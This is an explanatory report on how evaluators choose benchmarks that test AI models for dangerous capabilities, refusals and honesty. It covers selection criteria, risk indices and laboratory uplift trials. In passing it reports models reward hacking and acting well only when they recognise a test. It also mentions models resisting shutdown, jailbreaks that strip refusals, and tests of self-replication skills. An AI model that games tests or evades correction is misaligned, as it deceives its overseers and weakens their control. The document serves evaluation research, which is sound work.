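# How to Choose Benchmarks for Testing AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities and Safety

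## What are these benchmarks, and why must evaluators choose among them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks measure everyday skills such as mathematics or programming. Others measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, whether it refuses when asked for such help, and whether it stays honest when it has an incentive to lie. Companies and governments look at these scores when they decide whether a model is safe to release. There are far more of these benchmarks than any one team can run, so each evaluator picks a few, and the choice can make the same model look more or less dangerous.

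A harmless, invented example is a benchmark of 200 questions about baking. One question reads: "A loaf rose well in a warm kitchen, then collapsed before it reached the oven. What is the most likely cause? (a) too much salt; (b) too long a rise; (c) a cool oven; (d) too little yeast." The correct answer is (b), and a model's score is the percentage of the 200 questions it answers correctly. Random guessing yields about 25%, so a score of 30% is little evidence that the model knows about baking, while a score of 90% means it knows a good deal.

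Scoring rules are often more complicated in practice. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format for hacking tests, the model earns its point by breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string of text. Free-text answers need to be graded. For *Fortress*, a test of how models handle dangerous requests, Scale AI wrote a separate grading guide for each prompt and had a panel of other AI models apply it.

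*What are AI Benchmarks?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines the term in much the same way and warns that models may "game" a test and that a test may not reflect real-world needs. A model that had memorised the 200 baking answers would be gaming the test. The second problem is harder to spot. A model could answer every question about loaves correctly and still be little use to a beginner with wet dough stuck to the table. Similarly, a model that knows textbook biology may be little help to someone working at a laboratory bench.

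### Three kinds of benchmark

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do when it tries, including harmful things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on knowledge that could interest an attacker in biology, chemistry or computer security, belongs to this kind. A high score here is bad news for anyone assessing risk, because the model has more of what an attacker would want from it. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report from the monitoring platform of the organisation Concordia AI, the top score on the cyber part of WMDP rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. (A company that sells its model to network defenders might be pleased with the same number. The knowledge serves both sides.)

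A safeguard benchmark measures whether a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, and a high score is good. In the bakery, the item would be a request for a recipe that the owner has told the model to keep secret, and the model would earn a point for refusing. StrongREJECT, for example, covers 31 "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to drop its refusals. Only 40% of models scored above 80 on it in Concordia's first report. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a crude safeguard test, so Scale AI paired every malicious prompt in Fortress with a benign one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals. Lower is better for both, so an evaluator who wants to average Fortress with StrongREJECT must first convert the scores so that their scales run in the same direction.

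Propensity benchmarks measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose the bakery's model has instructions to sell yesterday's bread, and a customer asks whether the bread is fresh. The model scores a point if it answers truthfully. MASK measures honesty, and higher scores are better. Concordia found that only four models scored above 80 on it, while 30% scored below 50. Other propensity tests count bad behaviour, so lower scores are better. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan on reward hacking, which is exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked at a rate of 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

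Readers can easily mistake one kind of score for another. A model that gets 20% on a biology test may know little biology, or it may know plenty and have declined to answer most of the questions. A model that is able to do something harmful also won't necessarily try to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. Scores for propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says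 it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

Sources classify evaluations differently. EA Forum's *AI evaluations and standards*, for instance, uses only two categories: capability evaluations and "alignment" (or "safety") evaluations. The threefold split is more useful for choosing tests because a refusal and an honest answer are evidence about different things.

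### Risk domains

Evaluators sort catastrophic harms into risk domains and test each domain as a unit, but they group the harms differently. Concordia uses four domains: cyber offence, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and treats a model's ability to do AI research by itself as a separate concern. AISI reports on chemistry and biology together, and on cyber and autonomy separately.

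A domain's benchmark set is the group of benchmarks that an evaluator chooses to represent it. How the evaluator separates domains affects the set. For example, an evaluator who combines chemistry and biology into one domain can easily end up with five biology tests and one chemistry test.

### Who chooses, and what they decide

Developers choose benchmarks first, because they have the model before anyone else. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these frameworks, companies describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models, and typically name capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. They then have to find out whether a new model has those capabilities.

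The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of steps. The developer may begin by comparing the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may not need to test further. Otherwise, it can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to make the weapon, and test whether the model supplies it. The Forum's example is hands-on laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. The Forum says that in practice companies often run these steps in parallel or out of order.

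Evaluators use benchmarks mostly in the first of those steps, where a bad choice can also do the most damage because a reassuring score may end the inquiry. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench (practical biology research tasks), the biology part of WMDP, and Cybench (capture-the-flag hacking) as preliminary tests, with in-depth evaluations as a separate stage. Companies differ in how much weight they give the scores. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks and that most other companies do not.

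The decision can involve more than whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to public use, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. Benchmark scores are only one input to such a review.

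Government institutes such as AISI have to decide instead what to tell their governments and the public about the state of the technology. AISI reports, for example, that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years of experience. Reporting this kind of progress depends on having tests at several levels of difficulty.

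Independent monitors compare many companies' models over time. Concordia AI's platform began with models from 15 developers, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records a second version of the platform in July 2026. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 benchmarks. Both exist because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing, which follows no common standard. To fix that, a monitor must be able to run the same tests on every company's models, which rules out some tests that a developer could use on its own.

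Regulators mostly judge benchmarks that other people have chosen. In the European Union, the Code of Practice under the AI Act turns the law's principles into commitments for developers of the most powerful models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) summarises those commitments as a continuing cycle in which the developer identifies risks, assesses their likelihood and severity, reduces them, monitors the model after release and reports incidents. An official who receives such an assessment needs to know why the developer chose the tests behind it to decide whether they support the developer's claim.

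### Why nobody runs them all

Evaluators have many benchmarks to choose from. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 from the three years to March 2026 for agents alone, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps.

If each of 210 benchmarks had 500 questions, running them all on 30 models would mean collecting and marking 3.15 million answers, before any repeats. Each new model would add another 105,000. Agent tasks cost much more per item than multiple-choice questions because the model may take hundreds of steps on each.

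Evaluators would have to choose among benchmarks even with unlimited money, because some are worse than others. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality. Averaging the results of every available benchmark would mix well-designed tests with poorly designed ones.

To tell them apart, an evaluator starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an actor, or the AI model itself, could cause a given harm. Evaluators can't test most of those steps directly, because no responsible laboratory would let a model help release a pathogen, for example. They instead use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the harm. The P in WMDP stands for "proxy". Evaluators always have to ask whether a proxy measures what it is meant to measure, which is the question of construct validity.

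A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and computing effort that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer gave its model a sealed-off computer with a terminal, a code editor and standard penetration-testing tools for hacking tests. The same model with only a chat window would probably have scored lower, and a reader might have mistaken that score for the limit of its ability.

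Benchmarks develop two more problems as they age. The first is contamination, when a model's training data contains test questions or close variants, so the test measures memory instead of skill. One defence is a held-out test, whose questions the makers keep from the public and from model developers. Scale AI does this with part of Fortress, publishing 500 of the prompts and keeping a private set for its ranking. The second problem is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that evaluators can't tell them apart. The European Commission, in a summary of research on benchmarks, describes saturated tests as ineffective. Evaluators use the term "headroom" for the gap between the best models' scores and the maximum.

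Evaluators can also test models through red-teaming and human uplift studies. In red-teaming, experts attack the model without a fixed list of tasks, changing tactics as they learn what works. In a human uplift study, researchers give people a task, let some of them use the model, and measure how much better those people do than the rest. The Frontier Model Forum considers both methods better evidence of real-world risk than automated tests, but slower because they need people throughout. Evaluators keep using benchmarks despite these faults because they are comparatively quick to rerun on each new model.

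Four criteria help evaluators choose: relevance, testability, recency and diversity. A relevant benchmark measures something that bears on the harm in question. The evaluator can run a testable benchmark and trust its score. Newer benchmarks are preferable because models have had less time to master them or encounter them in training. A diverse set of tests covers different parts of the harm within one risk domain. Quality can conflict with reproducibility, however, because the test that best measures a harm may be secret, expensive or dependent on scarce experts, in which case no other party can run it and get the same result within statistical error.

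## Which selection criteria do evaluators publish, and where do they differ?

Evaluators have no agreed rules for choosing benchmarks. Independent monitors publish scores, but readers have to infer much of the reasoning from the tests they chose. Governments have begun to publish selection procedures, and the European Union sets standards for developers' evaluations. Some developers name the tests they use, while others say only that they ran tests.

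### How independent monitors choose

Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, highlights results from these benchmarks:

- **Cyber offence:** the WMDP questions on computer security, a part of CyberSecEval 2 in which models exploit software flaws, and Cybench.
- **Biological weapons:** BioLP-Bench, in which models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, and two parts of LAB-Bench, on planning cloning experiments and on reading DNA and protein sequences. SciKnowEval and the biology part of SOSBench measure how often models refuse harmful questions.
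- **Chemical weapons:** the WMDP questions on chemistry, and refusals on the chemistry part of SOSBench.
- **Loss of control:** MASK, the honesty test.

The report also uses StrongREJECT to measure resistance to jailbreaks. Other researchers had written and released all of these tests, so another team could run most of them and check the results. In biology and chemistry, Concordia measures both what a model knows and whether it refuses to share that knowledge.

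Some of Concordia's other choices look weaker. Concordia found that scores on the chemistry questions varied little between models, so that test can't do much to show which model is more dangerous, though the models may really know about the same amount of chemistry. For loss of control, Concordia argues that dishonesty is an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that scores on MASK, the honesty benchmark, track the risk, since a model could tell the truth throughout and still resist being switched off.

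Concordia turns its results into a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and reports a Risk Index for each domain. It also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which consists of the models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. The frontier identifies the worrying models without anyone having to decide how much safety makes up for a given amount of capability. Calculating an index requires that decision, which can change the ranking.

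Take two invented models. Model A scores 90 for capability and 80 for safety, and Model B scores 50 for both. Neither is both more capable and less safe than the other, so if these were the only two models, both would be on the frontier. One simple index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, as a fraction of 100:

- Model A: 90 × 0.20 = 18
- Model B: 50 × 0.50 = 25

Another simple index averages capability with the shortfall:

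- Model A: (90 + 20) / 2 = 55
- Model B: (50 + 50) / 2 = 50

Model B is riskier on the first index, and Model A is riskier on the second. Multiplying makes sense if near-perfect safeguards cancel out almost any capability, while averaging makes sense if a very capable model remains worrying however well it refuses harmful requests. Anyone who relies on an index should find out which assumption its makers chose.

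The assumption matters for real models too. In Concordia's first report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains. But a GPT-5 model had the top score on the LAB-Bench sequence questions, and a Claude model did better than human experts at planning cloning experiments. The low indices apply to models with working safeguards, so an evaluator who worries that someone will steal a model and retrain it to stop refusing should look at the capability scores alone.

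Concordia AI has since published a report for the first quarter of 2026. Its main finding is that safeguards against misuse are improving while loss-of-control safety stagnates. In an August update, after the launch of the platform's second version, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold". In the first report, the highest index in each domain had risen over a year by between 17% (chemical) and 50% (loss of control). New models may well account for the much larger rise, but a change in the benchmarks or the formula can also move an index a long way. The old and new figures are therefore comparable only if Concordia calculated both from the same tests in the same way.

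By contrast, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, has a dashboard that ranks models on separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The risk ranking averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, so the choice of tests has a lot of influence on the result. If three of the six tests measured refusals, refusals would make up half the index, even if nobody had decided to give them that much weight.

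Gray Swan writes its own tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers nine risk areas, and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can therefore read the results but can't rerun the tests. Concordia uses public benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun but which are more likely to end up in training data. For its tests of safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. It has run those two tests on 54 models each but its reward-hacking test on only 20, so a model's reward-hacking rank is relative to a much smaller group.

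### What governments recommend

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark testing. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Center drew on its own experience of testing models with US companies and on research into measurement.

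NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, calls the practices preliminary and says that consistent ones "are only beginning to emerge". The Center asked the public which practices were established, which were emerging, and whether anything in the draft was wrong. It also asked when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The Center does not plan to publish the replies, though it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Outside evaluators may therefore find it hard to learn which practices experts disputed.

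*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains more fully how to choose benchmarks. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. They wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built, and meant it to complement NIST's draft.

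An evaluator who follows the guide first writes down the purpose of the test, such as comparing several models or assessing the risk that people will misuse one for hacking. The evaluator then defines the construct, which is the specific ability to measure. The definition should be precise, acknowledge what it leaves out, and separate any component skills. "Biology" is too vague. "Finding the mistake in a written laboratory procedure" is better, but a model could fail at that by reading carelessly or by not knowing the science, and an evaluator would want to know which.

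Next, the evaluator surveys the public benchmarks. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running tests, include many of them. This is convenient, but an evaluator in a hurry may consider only those. The Network advises evaluators of the most capable models to check for saturation at this stage.

For each candidate benchmark, the evaluator records what it claims to measure and whether the claim is accurate, checking the questions themselves if possible. The evaluator then works out how the benchmark relates to the construct. Suppose the construct is the ability to help a beginner rescue wet dough. A test in which the model coaches beginners and a judge tastes the bread would measure this directly. The 200-question baking quiz from earlier is only related to it, so the evaluator would have to justify the connection using expert advice and knowledge of how beginners go wrong. For dangerous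 capabilities, the Network recommends using threat models for this. A benchmark may also be useful because it predicts a real-world outcome, even if its questions look nothing like the real task.

The right difficulty for a benchmark depends on its purpose. The Network says that a test that is too easy or too hard is no use for comparing models, and that a score of 10% means little without a comparison, such as a human expert's score. In Concordia's first report, for example, four models did better than human experts on BioLP-Bench. That result is enough to tell an evaluator whether any model has reached expert level at finding mistakes in procedures, but an evaluator who wanted to know which of the four was the most capable would also need to check how much room the test left for higher scores.

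The Network's remaining checks concern quality and practicality. Varied questions reduce the chance that a quirk shared by many of them will distort the score. More questions make it easier to detect a real difference between models. The checks also cover the risk of contamination, which test makers can reduce by keeping questions or answers private, as well as how much labour and computing the test requires, whether it works with many kinds of model, and whether other people have published results on the same benchmark.

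Some of these checks conflict. Published results from other teams help an evaluator notice mistakes. A benchmark that has been used for years will usually have more of these results, but it has also had more time to leak into training data. A private test is less likely to leak but may have few outside results for comparison. The Network lists both considerations without ranking them, so two evaluators could follow the same steps carefully and choose different tests.

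The guide is also narrow, covering only automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of propensity, and tests of agents that use tools over many steps. It therefore gives no specific advice on StrongREJECT, MASK, or the refusal tests in biology and chemistry, all of which are in Concordia's benchmark set. Cybench, also in that set, probably counts as an agent test. The Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to agents as well, and it refers readers to other guides on agents, including NIST's draft. Evaluators choosing a safeguard or propensity benchmark have to adapt the advice themselves.

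The Network worries that evaluators who want automatic marking may test what a computer can mark instead of the ability they care about. For example, a quiz with one right answer per question is much easier to mark automatically than advice to a nervous beginner. The Network wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to use automatic marking, and to check it against human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

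### What the European Union requires, and what developers publish

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the Network's summary of Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter. Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's ability rather than a marking error or a badly written prompt. A baking quiz with a wrong answer key lacks it. External validity means that the result holds in real-world conditions. Even an error-free baking quiz lacks external validity if its top scorers give useless advice in a kitchen.

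These requirements describe what a finished evaluation must achieve, but a developer still has to find tests that qualify. The Network describes how to choose them. METR (2025) has released a template that any developer can adapt for its own framework under the Code, with separate headings for selecting or building suitable evaluations, conducting them rigorously, and the evaluation team's qualifications and resources. The European Commission's research service has also published an outside study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). It is meant to inform policymakers and does not necessarily represent the Commission's position, so developers shouldn't treat it as part of the Code.

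Developers differ in how much they reveal about their own choices. In its review of dangerous capability tests, the Future of Life Institute found that one developer had named its biological and chemical tests: the WMDP questions in both subjects, BioLP-Bench, and the text-only part of a virology test called VCT. Meta said only that it had run expert-designed and other targeted evaluations on Llama 4, and gave no details of the method, so readers can't judge whether its tests were better or worse than the first developer's.

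xAI relies more on quantitative benchmarks than most developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI's framework set numerical thresholds but covered a narrow range of risks and did not specify what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. That criticism may be out of date, since the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that xAI and other companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks. The same edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits, so choosing a good benchmark does not ensure that a company will act on a bad score.

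Another drawback of naming public benchmarks in advance is that the developer knows exactly which questions its next model will face. Even if nobody cheats, staff who know that a particular score will decide a release have a reason to work on that score. The benefit is that other people can run the same tests, which makes the developer easier to hold to account.

A few developers and researchers explain their choices. One company whose framework appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ranks capabilities by their potential impact and by how feasible they are to measure. Considering feasibility saves effort, but it could push a serious danger down the list because no one has found a good way to test for it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from advanced models, justifies its hacking exercises by the skills an attacker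 needs, such as breaking into websites and taking software apart to see how it works. It also has 32 practice environments for testing whether a model can carry out an attack by itself, because a model that acts alone poses different risks from one that assists a human hacker.

### Where the criteria agree and differ

The table compares the main published approaches. The Concordia and Gray Swan columns describe what those organizations do, and the other columns describe what the publishers recommend or require. A dash means the criterion does not appear in the statements discussed above.

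| Criterion | International Network | NIST's announcement | EU Code | Concordia AI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Define the ability first, then justify the test's link to it | Define objectives when selecting benchmarks | External validity | Four domains of catastrophic harm | Nine risk areas |
| Testability | Consider labour, computing cost and compatibility | Benchmarks can help when time, expertise or resources are short | – | Tests that run on models from 15 developers | Its own researchers run the tests |
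| Recency | Check for saturation and contamination | – | – | New version of the platform in July 2026 | Private questions, to limit contamination |
| Diversity | Varied questions and good coverage of relevant tasks | – | – | Several kinds of test in biology, fewer in chemistry | Tests of misuse, safeguards and agent behaviour |
| Quality | Suitable difficulty, enough questions, checked marking | Validity is an aim | Internal validity | – | – |
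| Reproducibility | Check whether others have reported results | Reproducibility is an aim | Required | Tests that other researchers have released | Public results, private questions |

All five start from some form of relevance, but they differ in how much they ask for. Sorting tests into risk areas shows that each test covers the right subject. The Network also asks for a reason to believe that the score gives some information about the ability in question.

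Not all evaluators list recency as a criterion. The Network's steps for selecting a benchmark include checking whether the best models have saturated it and whether its questions may have leaked, but not how old it is. Age is at most a rough guide to either problem. A five-year-old test with secret questions and low scores would pass both checks, while a test released last month would fail the first if the best models already got nearly everything right.

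The Network uses "diversity" mainly to describe a single benchmark, whose questions should vary and cover the relevant tasks. An evaluator assembling a set of benchmarks also needs the benchmarks to differ from one another. Three quizzes could each contain a wide range of biology questions, but together they still wouldn't test whether a model can plan an experiment or refuse a dangerous request.

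The publishers differ most clearly on reproducibility. The EU requires it and NIST names it as an aim, while Gray Swan gives up some of it to protect its questions. The Network is the most explicit about testability and cost, and it admits that the field hasn't settled whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

The evidence behind the criteria is uneven. The advice to use many questions follows from ordinary statistics because, other things being equal, four times as many questions halve the margin of error. The advice on varied questions and private test items is plausible, and the Network gives a reason for each, but it cites no supporting studies. The technical report on hacking asserts that its exercises "directly correspond" to the skills used in a cyberattack. Researchers could test this claim by comparing models' scores with their success in realistic attacks.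 Similarly, Concordia could check whether models with low honesty scores on MASK misbehave more often when they act as agents.

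## Does the benchmark measure something that bears on the catastrophe?

A biology benchmark is relevant to biological weapons only if a model that scores higher would make an attack more likely to succeed. To argue for that, an evaluator has to connect five things: the harm, a threat model of how someone could cause it, the step in the threat model that stops most people, the skill that would get them past that step, and a test question that requires the skill. Each connection is an empirical claim that can be wrong.

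Suppose the harm is a deliberate outbreak. In one threat model, a person with no training tries to follow a published method. Experts may expect this person to get stuck in the laboratory, because experiments often fail for reasons that no paper mentions. The useful skill would then be working out what went wrong, and a benchmark question that tests this skill would describe a failed experiment and ask for the most likely cause.

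### Where the argument can fail

An evaluator can start from the wrong threat model. Tests of whether a model helps untrained people are poor evidence of whether it would help a team of trained scientists do something new. METR (2026) expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Evaluators will therefore probably collect more evidence about novices than about experts, whether or not novices are the main danger.

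Experts can also misjudge which step stops people. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of thinking up new biological threats. An evaluator who ran only that test would miss any help the model could give with the other steps.

A model's skill may not carry over to the people who need it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of 322 questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model alone scored 43.8%, while virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later let novices use o3 and several other models on the same test. The novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so much of the models' knowledge did not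 make it into the novices' answers.

A VCT question may be easier than the real problem because its writer has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the relevant details. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the VCT, told TIME that a typical question gives the virus, the type of cell, the conditions, the time elapsed and some information about what has gone wrong. A novice in the lab may not know which of those details matter, or may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

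Construct validity concerns only whether a test's questions measure the skill they are meant to measure. A test could measure troubleshooting perfectly and still be irrelevant if attackers mostly fail for some other reason.

### Where four biology benchmarks fit

The table places four widely used benchmarks in the argument. None of them involves a person doing laboratory work.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What the score bears on | What a high score leaves open |
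|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Answers multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could interest an attacker | Background knowledge for many steps | Whether the model can apply the knowledge to a particular experiment |
| LAB-Bench | Does research tasks at a computer, such as planning an experiment or reading a DNA sequence | Planning and analysis | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
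| BioLP-Bench | Looks for mistakes in written laboratory procedures | Checking a plan before work begins | Whether the model would catch mistakes that a person makes while working |
| VCT | Diagnoses problems in virology experiments | Troubleshooting | Whether a novice could describe the problem and use the answer |

Newer tests come closer to the decisions that people make in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of real projects up to the moment when the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The agents then had to choose one themselves, and the researchers marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often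 had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it, a failure that a quiz would have missed. The test has only 20 tasks, though, and it treats the laboratory's decision as the right one.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may be tidier than the ambiguous results of daily lab work. Neither of these tests targets weapons, and they are relevant to weapons only to the extent that an attacker would face the same kinds of decisions.

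### Different assessments need different tests

How closely a benchmark has to resemble an attack depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Developers follow steps that range from comparing models to simulating part of an attack. These steps correspond to three types of assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's report: relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. Its tests need to separate weaker models from stronger ones and track ability across many tasks, but they don't need to resemble an attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists WMDP and LAB-Bench for this purpose, along with general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. During training, developers can also use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a new model is worse than the old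 one at everything in biology, it's unlikely to be more dangerous at one particular step of an attack. But the comparison can mislead when a model has improved in a narrow area that the general tests barely cover.

For a bottleneck assessment, evaluators need a test of the particular skill that experts think attackers lack, and a reference point, usually the score of human experts. One of the Frontier Model Forum's examples is virology troubleshooting questions with an expert baseline. Evaluators also need a version of the model that rarely refuses, since an attacker may be able to remove or bypass its refusals. WMDP is less suitable here because it tests general knowledge, which attackers may not lack.

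In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a long part of the attack using safe substitutes. For biology, this usually means a human uplift study with novices. For hacking, a model might have to find and exploit unknown flaws in a practice system without human guidance. The evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which step is hardest, so a wrong guess about the bottleneck matters less.

The Frontier Model Forum considers these simulations extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. METR also favors periodic trials but doesn't think money is the main obstacle. It puts the cost of one large laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for building the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.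 METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks developers run in between are still a good guide.

### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

Two research teams published studies in February 2026 that tested the argument on people, mostly with models from the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer, including questions from the VCT and LAB-Bench. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants, and the models often did better alone than with a novice.

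Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stand in for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence, and the core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. They chose models with high scores on tests that included the VCT and used versions without safety classifiers, so such filters can't explain the result.

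Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models' test scores would have been a very poor forecast of what novices achieved with them.

The models may still have been useful. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the organisation that ran the trial, points out that the chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each. Someone with a 40% chance at each would finish all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). When so few people succeed, one or two lucky ones can change which group is ahead. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of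 success.

They therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks: the core three, measuring liquids, and measuring genetic material. They estimate that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. They did this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

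The interval doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by that limit gives about 15.5%. Whether such an increase is tolerable depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The evidence that AI helped was clearer for smaller steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the internet group. An evaluator who counted only finished projects would have missed these differences.

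The trial also tested the experts' view of what stops novices. Many experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from practice or a mentor, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested. A bottleneck test based on the experts' original view could have measured help with a step that many novices can do on their own.

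### Why the scores and the laboratory disagreed

One possible explanation is that experts write the questions and know how to judge the answers, while a novice may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues also suggest that their participants may have used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped.

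*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation from the participants' conversations and notebooks, which show that the models often gave wrong advice. In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main problem. The notebooks show that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). It could be lower, since nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials.

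This matters for choosing benchmarks because people can do this planning entirely at a computer. The models scored well on biology tests but still failed at a computer-based part of the job when a novice asked the questions. A benchmark for this threat model should therefore include vague, badly worded requests that leave out important details, as well as an expert's neat summary of the problem.

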